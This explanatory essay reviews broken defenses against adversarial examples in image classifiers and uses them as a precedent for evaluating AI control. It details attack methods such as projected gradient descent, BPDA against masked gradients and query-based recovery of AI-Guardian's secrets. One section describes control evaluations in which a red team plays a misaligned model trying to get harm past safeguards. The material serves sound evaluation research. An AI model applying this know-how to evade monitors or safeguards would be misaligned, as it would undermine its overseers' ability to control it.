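# Broken Defenses Against Adversarial Examples as a Precedent for Evaluating AI Control

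## What a defense claims and what a test can show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, which are photographs, a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories) puts the copy in an unrelated category. From about 2016 on, researchers published many defenses, meaning models or added components meant to resist such changes, and other researchers broke most of them. By early 2019 the failures were common enough that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses properly. AI control, a younger field, now faces a related problem because it tests safeguards against AI models that may be working against the people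 who run them.

The usual illustration of an adversarial example is an altered photograph of a cat. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye starts with a photograph of a tabby and Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Athalye arbitrarily chose "guacamole" as the target label and allowed each color value to change by at most two steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use. After a hundred small adjustments, the picture looked the same, but the network labeled it guacamole. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed a similar cat to AI alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The model was 88% confident in "tabby cat" before the change and 99% confident in "guacamole" after it. Mislabeling a cat harms nobody, as Carlini said, but the worry is that a model with a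 good record on ordinary inputs can fail this badly on nearly identical ones.

### The attacker a defense is meant to stop

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that is a small distance from the original and that the classifier gets wrong. The limit on that distance is written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε), and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single color value, so a limit of 2/255 means that no value in the picture changed by more than that. Another, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary straight-line distance and combines the changes across the whole picture. Either limit rests on the assumption that a change this small never turns a cat into something else, so a new label must be a mistake.

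Epsilon is one part of a threat model, which states what kind of attacker the defense is meant to stop. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label, or a specific one such as guacamole. In some settings one kind of mistake matters much more than the other. Someone who runs a malware detector, for example, worries mainly about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Epsilon limits the attacker's capabilities. Without it, the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of real guacamole, which no defense could stop.

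An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where they can at most send inputs and see outputs, to white-box access, where they know the model, its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing in the white-box setting. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system must stay safe even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. A defense that survives a fully informed attacker also survives an ignorant one, but the reverse isn't always true.

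A defense can be tested only if its threat model is stated. If a paper says only that its model is "robust", then either no experiment could contradict it or almost any experiment would, depending on how the word is read. A stated threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defense. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 1.5 or less, an attack that needs a larger change, or a different kind of change, doesn't break the defense, though it may reveal something useful about the model.

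Such claims are narrow, and Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't stay within ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits. They justify working on the narrow problem by arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under looser rules too.

### Robust accuracy and the search for the worst case

With the threat model fixed, a single number can express how well a defense works. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of inputs on which the classifier is right for every change the threat model allows. Written out for a classifier $f$, pictures $x$ with correct labels $y$, and a distance $D$:

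$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' :\, D(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\right]$$

In the formula, each altered copy $x'$ within epsilon of a picture scores 1 if the classifier gets it right and 0 if not. The minimum takes the lowest of these scores, so one misclassified copy gives the whole picture a 0. The $\mathbb{E}$ then averages these worst-case scores over pictures to give the robust accuracy.

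A few hundred or a few thousand pictures give a decent estimate of the average, but the minimum is hard to find. The cat picture holds 299 × 299 × 3 color values, and under a limit of 2/255 each can take up to five levels, so the number of possible copies has about 187,000 digits, far too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard for these distance limits, which means that no one knows a fast method that always works, even for networks with a single layer.

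So researchers search for a bad copy instead, and the usual search is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which gives, for each color value in the picture, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how steeply. Training a network uses the same machinery to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, one step looks like this:

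$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The search begins at the original picture or at a random point within epsilon of it. It computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at the current picture $x^t$, keeps only the sign for each color value (up or down), and moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the limit back to the nearest allowed value. These steps repeat until the loss stops rising, and a careful attacker restarts from other random points in case the first run got stuck.

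Athalye used a variant of this method on the cat image. The aim was one particular wrong label, so each step lowered the loss for "guacamole" instead of raising the loss for the correct label, as the formula above does. The loss for "guacamole" was 4.19 after ten steps, 0.58 after twenty and 0.009 after a hundred. The probability the network assigned to that label therefore rose from about 1.5% to 56% to 99%.

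Mądry and colleagues tested whether the search finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. They trained their own defense against this search. They also admitted that much worse points might exist in isolated spots that the search never reaches, so even the standard tool is not guaranteed to find the worst case.

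Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Once an attack finds an adversarial example for a picture, that picture scores 0 permanently. If the attack finds none, the picture scores 1, but a stronger attack could still lower that score to 0.

This happened on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that goes with Croce and colleagues' paper. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. An ordinary undefended network on the list classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack. The first-place model gets 93.68% and 73.71%, so some defenses do help. The second-place model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that the leaderboard runs on every entry. Someone then attacked the same model with a method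 fitted to its design, and its score fell to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a survey of 186 robust models, still lists it as the most robust on this track, based on the older figure. The survey is mainly about how much accuracy on unaltered pictures robust models give up. That model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended one.

For some networks, researchers can also set a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to a given picture will fool the model. One entry on the leaderboard has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But that model gets only 44.73% of unaltered pictures right, and the proof covers only the pictures in the test set. For most defenses, the proved figure, where one can be computed, is far below the measured figure, and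 the true value lies somewhere between them.

### Two ways for an attack to fail

A defense is claimed to ensure that no change within epsilon to any of these pictures makes the model misclassify it, no matter who searches for one or how. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. A test tries only a finite number of changes, so it can refute the claim by finding one that succeeds but can't prove it by finding none. As Athalye and colleagues point out, the burden is therefore very uneven, since an attacker needs only one such change and a defender has to show that none exists.

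When a search finds no adversarial examples, the model may therefore have few of them, or it may have many that this attack can't find. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the second possibility obscurity. They define it as the average loss under the worst allowed changes, minus the average loss under the changes that a particular attack found. Obscurity is never negative, so any error makes the defense look stronger than it is, whereas an ordinary accuracy test on randomly drawn pictures may come out a little high or a little low. Nobody can compute obscurity directly, because doing so requires the worst case that the search was trying to find, so a good score in a results table may reflect either a strong defense or a weak attack.

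The second explanation is plausible. Some networks have no useful gradients for the standard search to follow, a condition called gradient masking. Attack code also contains mistakes. Carlini and colleagues write that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how people apply them, and that such errors are hard to notice, particularly for someone who has just spent months building the defense and wants it to work. They therefore strongly emphasize adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works.

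None of this makes a failed attack worthless. How much it is worth depends on how hard the attack was looking, and Carlini and colleagues have an example that shows how little a lazy search can be worth. Imagine a system that fails once in a billion random inputs, and a tester who tries a million of them. The chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1-\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^{10^{6}}\approx 0.0009995,$$

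just under 0.1%. In more than 999 cases out of 1,000 the tester goes home with a spotless record, the same record that a perfect system would have produced. An even chance of catching the fault would take nearly 700 million tries.

An attacker searches for faults deliberately. The search for guacamole took only a hundred steps because each step used the model's own gradients to decide where to look next. Testing with an attacker is useful even to people who don't expect to face one. If a capable attacker who is trying to cause a failure can't do it, bad luck probably won't either, which is why Carlini recommended the adversarial view to alignment researchers. The less capable the attacker, the weaker this inference is.

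### The same claim about an AI model

In AI control, the possible attacker is the model itself. Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines an AI as controlled if it is unable to cause damage even when it is egregiously misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict badly with what its developers intended. Control researchers set aside whether a given model has such goals and ask whether the safeguards would hold if it did. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report on the field's second annual conference, presents this as the approach's main attraction, since a model's abilities are easier to test than its goals. UK AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the test, called a control evaluation, as a game between a blue team, which designs and runs the safeguards, and a red team, which plays the uncooperative model and tries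 to get harm past them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the red team can prompt or retrain the real model to attempt some harmless stand-in for damage, to see how far it gets. Companies have begun to submit to such tests. The conference report mentions one in which David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security.

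A blue team hopes to show that its safeguards prevent an unacceptable outcome for every strategy within the model's abilities. This claim is universal, like that of an image defense. The model's abilities limit the claim much as epsilon does for images, though they can't be expressed as a single number. A red team can try only a finite list of strategies. If all of them fail, the safeguards may be sound, or the red team may have missed something that the model would have found. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is safe to deploy, therefore treats a red team's failure as weak evidence unless the team is better than the model at subverting safeguards.

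When attacks on a safeguard fail, evaluators need to tell whether the safeguard is strong or the attacks were weak. Researchers on image defenses worked for years on a small version of this problem, and by Carlini's count they wrote more than nine thousand papers. In their version, a number limits how much the attacker can change an image, and the search for an attack is mostly calculus. How much of what they learned still holds when the attacker is an AI model?

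## Which defenses were broken and which held

The record of broken defenses starts with defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it the following summer. Researchers have since re-tested dozens of other defenses, and most of those failed.

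### From distillation to the thirteen defenses of 2020

An image classifier first computes a raw score for each category, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Distillation adds a temperature $T$ to that function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for category $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before using it.

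The network learns to produce scores about a hundred times larger than usual to make up for the division by 100 during training. At temperature 1 the scores are no longer divided, so the top category gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the rest get nearly 0. The gradient is then so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and an attack that follows the gradient fails. Papernot and colleagues had noticed the tiny gradients, which they reported as $10^{30}$ times smaller than before, and offered them as the explanation for the defense's success.

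Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put the division by $T$ back inside the attack and made two other small changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the modified attack made the distilled network output the wrong digit they had chosen for 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. It changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network, so distillation provided no added protection against it.

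Days later Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that this attack still failed when they applied the same rescaling trick, and said they couldn't explain why. But their three new attacks succeeded against distillation on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

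Raising the temperature in defensive distillation made the original attack less effective but gave no protection against a stronger one. In the original tests, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$, which looked like evidence that the defense worked. With the stronger attack, temperature made no difference to how much the attacker had to change an image (the correlation was −0.05).

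Meanwhile, other researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection against attackers who knew different amounts about each detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. One of them, which monitors the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST because it picked up faint marks that the attack left on the black border around the digits. On CIFAR-10, where images have no such border, it could not distinguish altered images from ordinary ones.

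Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knew everything about the defense by treating "adversarial" as one more category and searching for images that avoided it while still fooling the classifier. Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against this attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST. One detector forced the attacker to make changes to MNIST digits nearly twice as large (an average ℓ2 distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05), at which point people begin to notice them. Hiding a detector's weights didn't protect it, because an attacker could train a similar detector on different data, attack that one, and use the resulting images against the original. This worked 98% of the time against one of the ten.

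The next large re-test, by Athalye and colleagues, covered the nine defenses in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers without useful gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, succeeding on 45% of its MNIST digits. The remaining two defenses used adversarial training, and their reported figures held.

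Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses, replaces each color value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack, but accuracy was only 30% in the re-test. Adversarial training alone does better, so adding thermometer encoding had weakened a working defense.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from recent papers at three top conferences, even though nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

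### Breaks since 2023

By 2023, guidance on testing defenses had existed for years, but top venues still accepted some with serious testing errors. AI-Guardian appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. It pastes a secret pattern over part of each picture and secretly shuffles the category labels, on the theory that an attacker who doesn't know the secrets can't fool it. Its designers claimed 98% robustness.

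Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the defense's secrets by querying the model. If changing one pixel leaves the output unchanged, the secret pattern must cover that pixel, so 785 queries are enough to map the covered area of a 28 × 28 digit. Carlini then recovered the shuffled labels from the public part of the model and the pattern itself through a gradient search. Each step worked perfectly on all 100 models in the trials. Using these secrets, the attack made the official models give a wrong label of Carlini's choice on 92% of pictures, and the models classified none correctly. GPT-4 wrote the attack code, and AI-Guardian's designers accepted the result.

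A year later the same conference accepted Sabre, which filters a picture before classifying it. Its designers reported that it cut the best attacks' success on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their test code used a crude approximation of the filter's gradient, although the real gradient was available and much more useful. A one-line change that restored the real gradient reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%.

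Sabre's designers released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a tiny edit. Two versions rounded the picture's values, which again made the gradient unusable. The last, from June 2024, dropped the rounding, but the standard attack raised the model's accuracy to 100%. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 4%. In reply to the original criticism, the designers said the filter removes noise from clean and attacked pictures alike, which in their view explained why accuracy could rise under attack. They also said they had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

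This is almost certainly the break that Carlini demonstrated in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk given in July 2024 according to the organizers' session list, *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024). The model's accuracy was 92% on ordinary pictures, rose to 100% under its designers' own attack, and dropped to 5% after a one-character fix. Carlini didn't name the defense, but the venue, the year, the odd rise to 100% and the fix all match Sabre.

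Defenses that hide the gradient were still failing in 2025. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, scored 78.84% against the ordinary white-box attack but 0.98% when the attack took its gradients from a substitute network. Compression models that rebuild images more realistically lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. They may be better defenses, or the right attack may not have been found yet.

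The table lists the main re-tests for which there are figures, including the two ICLR papers that held up.

| Defense | Measure | Claimed or first measured | Re-measured | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Attack success, MNIST | 0.45% | 96.4%, then 100% | Carlini and Wagner, 2016 |
| Inner-layer detector | Adversarial examples caught, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | Carlini and Wagner, 2017 |
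| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| PixelDefend | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| Random resizing and padding | Accuracy under attack, large photographs | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.015) | 16% | 15% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
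| Adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | Claim upheld | 47% | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| AI-Guardian | Resistance to targeted attack, MNIST | 98% | 8% | Carlini, 2023 |
| Sabre, original code | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 100% | Carlini, 2024 |
| Sabre, fourth version | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 4% | Carlini, 2024 |
| Hyperprior compression | Accuracy under attack | 78.84% | 0.98% | *Keep It Real*, 2025 |

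### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attacker's search part of the training process. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, the defender looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N}\ell(x+\delta;\,y;\,F_\theta)\right]$$

For the inner maximum, the attacker finds the change $\delta$, within epsilon, that gives the network $F_\theta$ the highest loss $\ell$ on a picture $x$ with correct label $y$. For the outer minimum, the defender chooses the weights that keep this worst loss low on average. The defender approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. For each batch of training pictures, the defender attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that it does better on the altered pictures.

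This procedure doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way, their attacks worked normally and succeeded about as often as its designers had reported. The network classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The defense "held" in the sense that a serious attempt did not lower its published figure, but the network still failed on more than half the pictures.

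The quality of the search used in training matters a great deal. Thermometer encoding did so badly when combined with adversarial training because its designers had trained against a weaker search, and the network never learned to resist a better one. Cascade adversarial training, the other ICLR defense whose figure stood, trains partly on attacks made against an earlier network. It was a weak defense, but its designers had tested it with a strong attack and correctly reported only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues gets over 70%.

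*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defenses that survive adaptive attacks, but lists three limits. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and gives protection that doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. It scales poorly partly because a seven-step search adds seven gradient computations to every one that ordinary training needs. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks gains limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

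### Randomized smoothing

Among the defenses that come with a proof, the best known is randomized smoothing, in the form that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each noisy copy, and gives the picture whichever label wins the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation written as the Greek letter sigma (σ). If the winning label has a probability of at least $p_A$ under this noise and every other label has at most $p_B$, then no change with an ℓ2 size below $R$ can alter the winner:

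$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point.

The proof works because moving the picture a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by only $r$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much any label's share of the votes can change. In the worst case the winner's share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ while the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. Setting these equal and solving for $r$ gives the formula for $R$.

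Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, and the winning label gets 99% of the votes. Then $p_A$ is 0.99, $p_B$ is 0.01, and

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\left(2.326-(-2.326)\right)\approx 1.16.$$

At that distance each label's share could reach 50%, and the guarantee runs out.

A radius of 1.16 measures the combined change across the whole picture, so small changes to every color value can add up to more than that. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.74, which is outside the guarantee. In a photograph the size of the one in the guacamole example, a change of 1.16 spread evenly is little more than half a step per color value, and that attack was allowed two steps. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the proved radius is typically smaller than changes people can't see.

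More noise would widen the radius, but only if the classifier still gives the same answer on nearly all of the much noisier copies, which gets harder as the noise grows. The voting also takes a lot of computation, because every answer requires many runs of the classifier. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the defender estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with high probability, at a level the defender chooses.

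Provable defenses against other kinds of attacker have improved. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) considers an attacker who can make any change within a patch covering 2.4% of a traffic-sign image. Mask-aware training raised the share of test images that PatchCleanser, an older method, could certify from 1.7% to 53.5% on one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% on another. Each image took 666 runs of the network, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the patch.

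When Carlini (2024) reviewed a decade of work in *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, the largest models used neither adversarial training nor smoothing. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary gradient search against publicly available vision models and sent the altered images to six commercial AI models whose workings they couldn't see. The attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time in tests on disguising a person's identity and getting explicit images past filters.

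### How far the record can be generalized

Neither seven of nine nor thirteen of thirteen is a general failure rate for defenses, though the first, from ICLR 2018, comes closest. Athalye and colleagues left out only three papers, two that offered proofs and one that claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, so their nine were close to a census of one class of accepted papers. (They did include one detection method whose designers said they hadn't meant it as a defense.) But all nine came from one conference in one year, so the figure doesn't cover papers that were rejected, came later or appeared elsewhere.

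Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses in their 2020 paper differently. They picked defenses that each illustrated an idea, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They didn't drop any after seeing the results, so the set isn't limited to their successful attacks. But a set chosen for variety can include few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, the family with the best record. Tramèr and colleagues also claim only that the evidence for the thirteen defenses was worthless, and don't claim the same of the techniques behind them.

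The recent cases are even weaker evidence of how often defenses break. Carlini has said he chose AI-Guardian because it had appeared at a top security conference and was obviously insecure. Those are good reasons to write a paper about a defense, but a sample chosen that way is far from representative.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a collection of defenses for testing AI agents. They started from almost every paper posted to a large preprint server in ten years and found 1,652 that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. Of these, 211 clearly did, came with code and differed enough from one another. They could get the code to run for only 46 papers, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They also count just over thirty published defenses that later work has shown to be ineffective. That is under 2% of the 1,652, but it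 isn't a failure rate, since most of the rest have probably never faced a serious outside attack. Researchers have little reason to attempt one, because the field doesn't usually treat breaking a single defense as a publishable result.

Even without a representative sample, the record supports a narrower conclusion that when a new defense has no proof, a high score in its designers' own tests is weak evidence until someone else has tried hard to lower it. Re-tests could only lower the reported accuracies, but the size of the errors is surprising. Competent researchers reported 80% or 90% when the true figure was near zero, and reviewers at the most selective conferences believed them. This was still happening eight years after distillation was broken.

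## How a defense can make an attack fail without being robust

Many of the broken defenses had the same fault. Small changes to the input could still fool the model, but the standard attack had no gradient to follow. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this fault gradient masking.

A staircase function shows how it works. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used this one:

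$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}$$

The function $h$ rounds $x$ up to the next multiple of $1/c$. Suppose $c=10$ and a picture has a single color value, $x=0.43$. Then $h(x)$ is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 until $x$ passes 0.5. The slope is zero at 0.43 and everywhere else except at the edges of the steps, where it doesn't exist. Yet $h$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

Now suppose a classifier is wrong whenever $h$ exceeds 0.55, and an attacker starts at $x = 0.43$ and may change $x$ by up to 0.1. Every value above 0.5 and up to 0.53 is an adversarial example, but projected gradient descent never reaches one. Each step moves $x$ by a fixed amount times the sign of the slope, and the slope at 0.43 is zero, so $x$ never moves. A random starting point within the allowed range would be an adversarial example 15% of the time, but in a real picture with thousands of color values, random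 changes almost never work.

An attacker who compares the function's values at two distant points does better:

$$\frac{h(0.53)-h(0.33)}{0.2}=\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.2}=1$$

This method, called finite differences, recovers the overall upward trend. It is slow on pictures because the attacker has to vary each color value separately. Computing one gradient for a 200 × 200 color picture takes 120,001 queries to the model, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

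Goodfellow's staircase had 255 steps. Image files already store colors in steps of 1/255, so this staircase leaves every stored picture unchanged. A network with the staircase in front of it gives the same answers as before, and the same adversarial pictures fool it. But the network's gradient is now zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow was criticizing CLEVER, a score that samples gradients near a picture to estimate how large a change would fool the network. The sampled gradients would all be zero, so CLEVER would rate the network as extremely robust, with no warning that anything was wrong.

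Goodfellow counts a gradient as masked if it is useless for any reason, including being too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Gradients can be masked by accident. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found that networks stored at low precision have vanishing gradients and so look more robust than they are. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces inflated robustness figures to label smoothing, a common training trick that replaces a label of "100% cat" with a slightly less certain one.

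Obfuscated gradients are gradient masking caused by a defense's own design. Athalye and colleagues divide them into three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and give a way to get around each.

### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, is an example. In the string of $l$ ones and zeros that stands for a color value $x$, digit $k$ is

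$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. It was meant to make networks behave less linearly, since one theory is that their nearly linear behavior causes adversarial examples. But each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is constant everywhere else, so an attacker can't follow a gradient back to the image. The designers therefore wrote their own attack, which searched over the digits, and used it for both adversarial training and testing.

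Athalye and colleagues got around the missing slope with a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A network computes its answer from front to back, in the forward pass. It then computes the gradient from back to front, in the backward pass, by multiplying together the slopes of all the steps, so a single step with zero slope makes the whole product zero. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces that step, on the backward pass only, with a smooth function that gives similar results.

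The simplest case is a filter $g$ that cleans a picture without changing it much, so that $g(x)\approx x$. The function $x$ has a slope of 1, and the attacker uses that slope for the filter:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker filters the picture, computes the ordinary gradient at the filtered version, and uses it to adjust the unfiltered one. For the staircase, this gives the same slope of 1 as finite differences, without the extra queries. Mucsányi and colleagues use the example of JPEG compression, which destroys the gradient by rounding numbers but leaves the picture looking almost the same.

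A thermometer code doesn't look like the color value it replaces, so this attack needs a different stand-in. Athalye and colleagues chose

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k=\min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1).$$

For 0.66 it gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros, and rounding these up gives back the original digits. The stand-in has a slope of 1 for every digit that is on and 0 for the others. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the loss $L$ for a color value by adding up the network's gradients for the digits that are on:

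$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\approx\sum_{k<lx}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network kept 50% accuracy under the designers' attack at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at about half that limit and to 0% at the full limit. When the network also had adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed 80% accuracy using the designers' attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%.

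The attack must use the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, their attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective. This is probably because the network was trained on ones and zeros, so an attack that feeds it values like 0.56 and 0.06 is optimized for inputs the real system never receives. Even on the backward pass alone, the stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

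A defense can also have a gradient that misleads an attacker. One detector in the ICLR 2018 set measured how far a picture lay from its nearest neighbors in the network's inner layers. An attacker can compute the gradient of that distance, but that gradient accounts only for the current neighbors, and the neighbors change as the picture changes. The designers' own attack on the detector never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

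### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses add randomness, so the gradient differs every time the attacker computes it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299 × 299 picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This allows 12,528 arrangements. A gradient computed for one arrangement shows how to fool the network in that arrangement, but the defense will probably use another when it classifies the picture.

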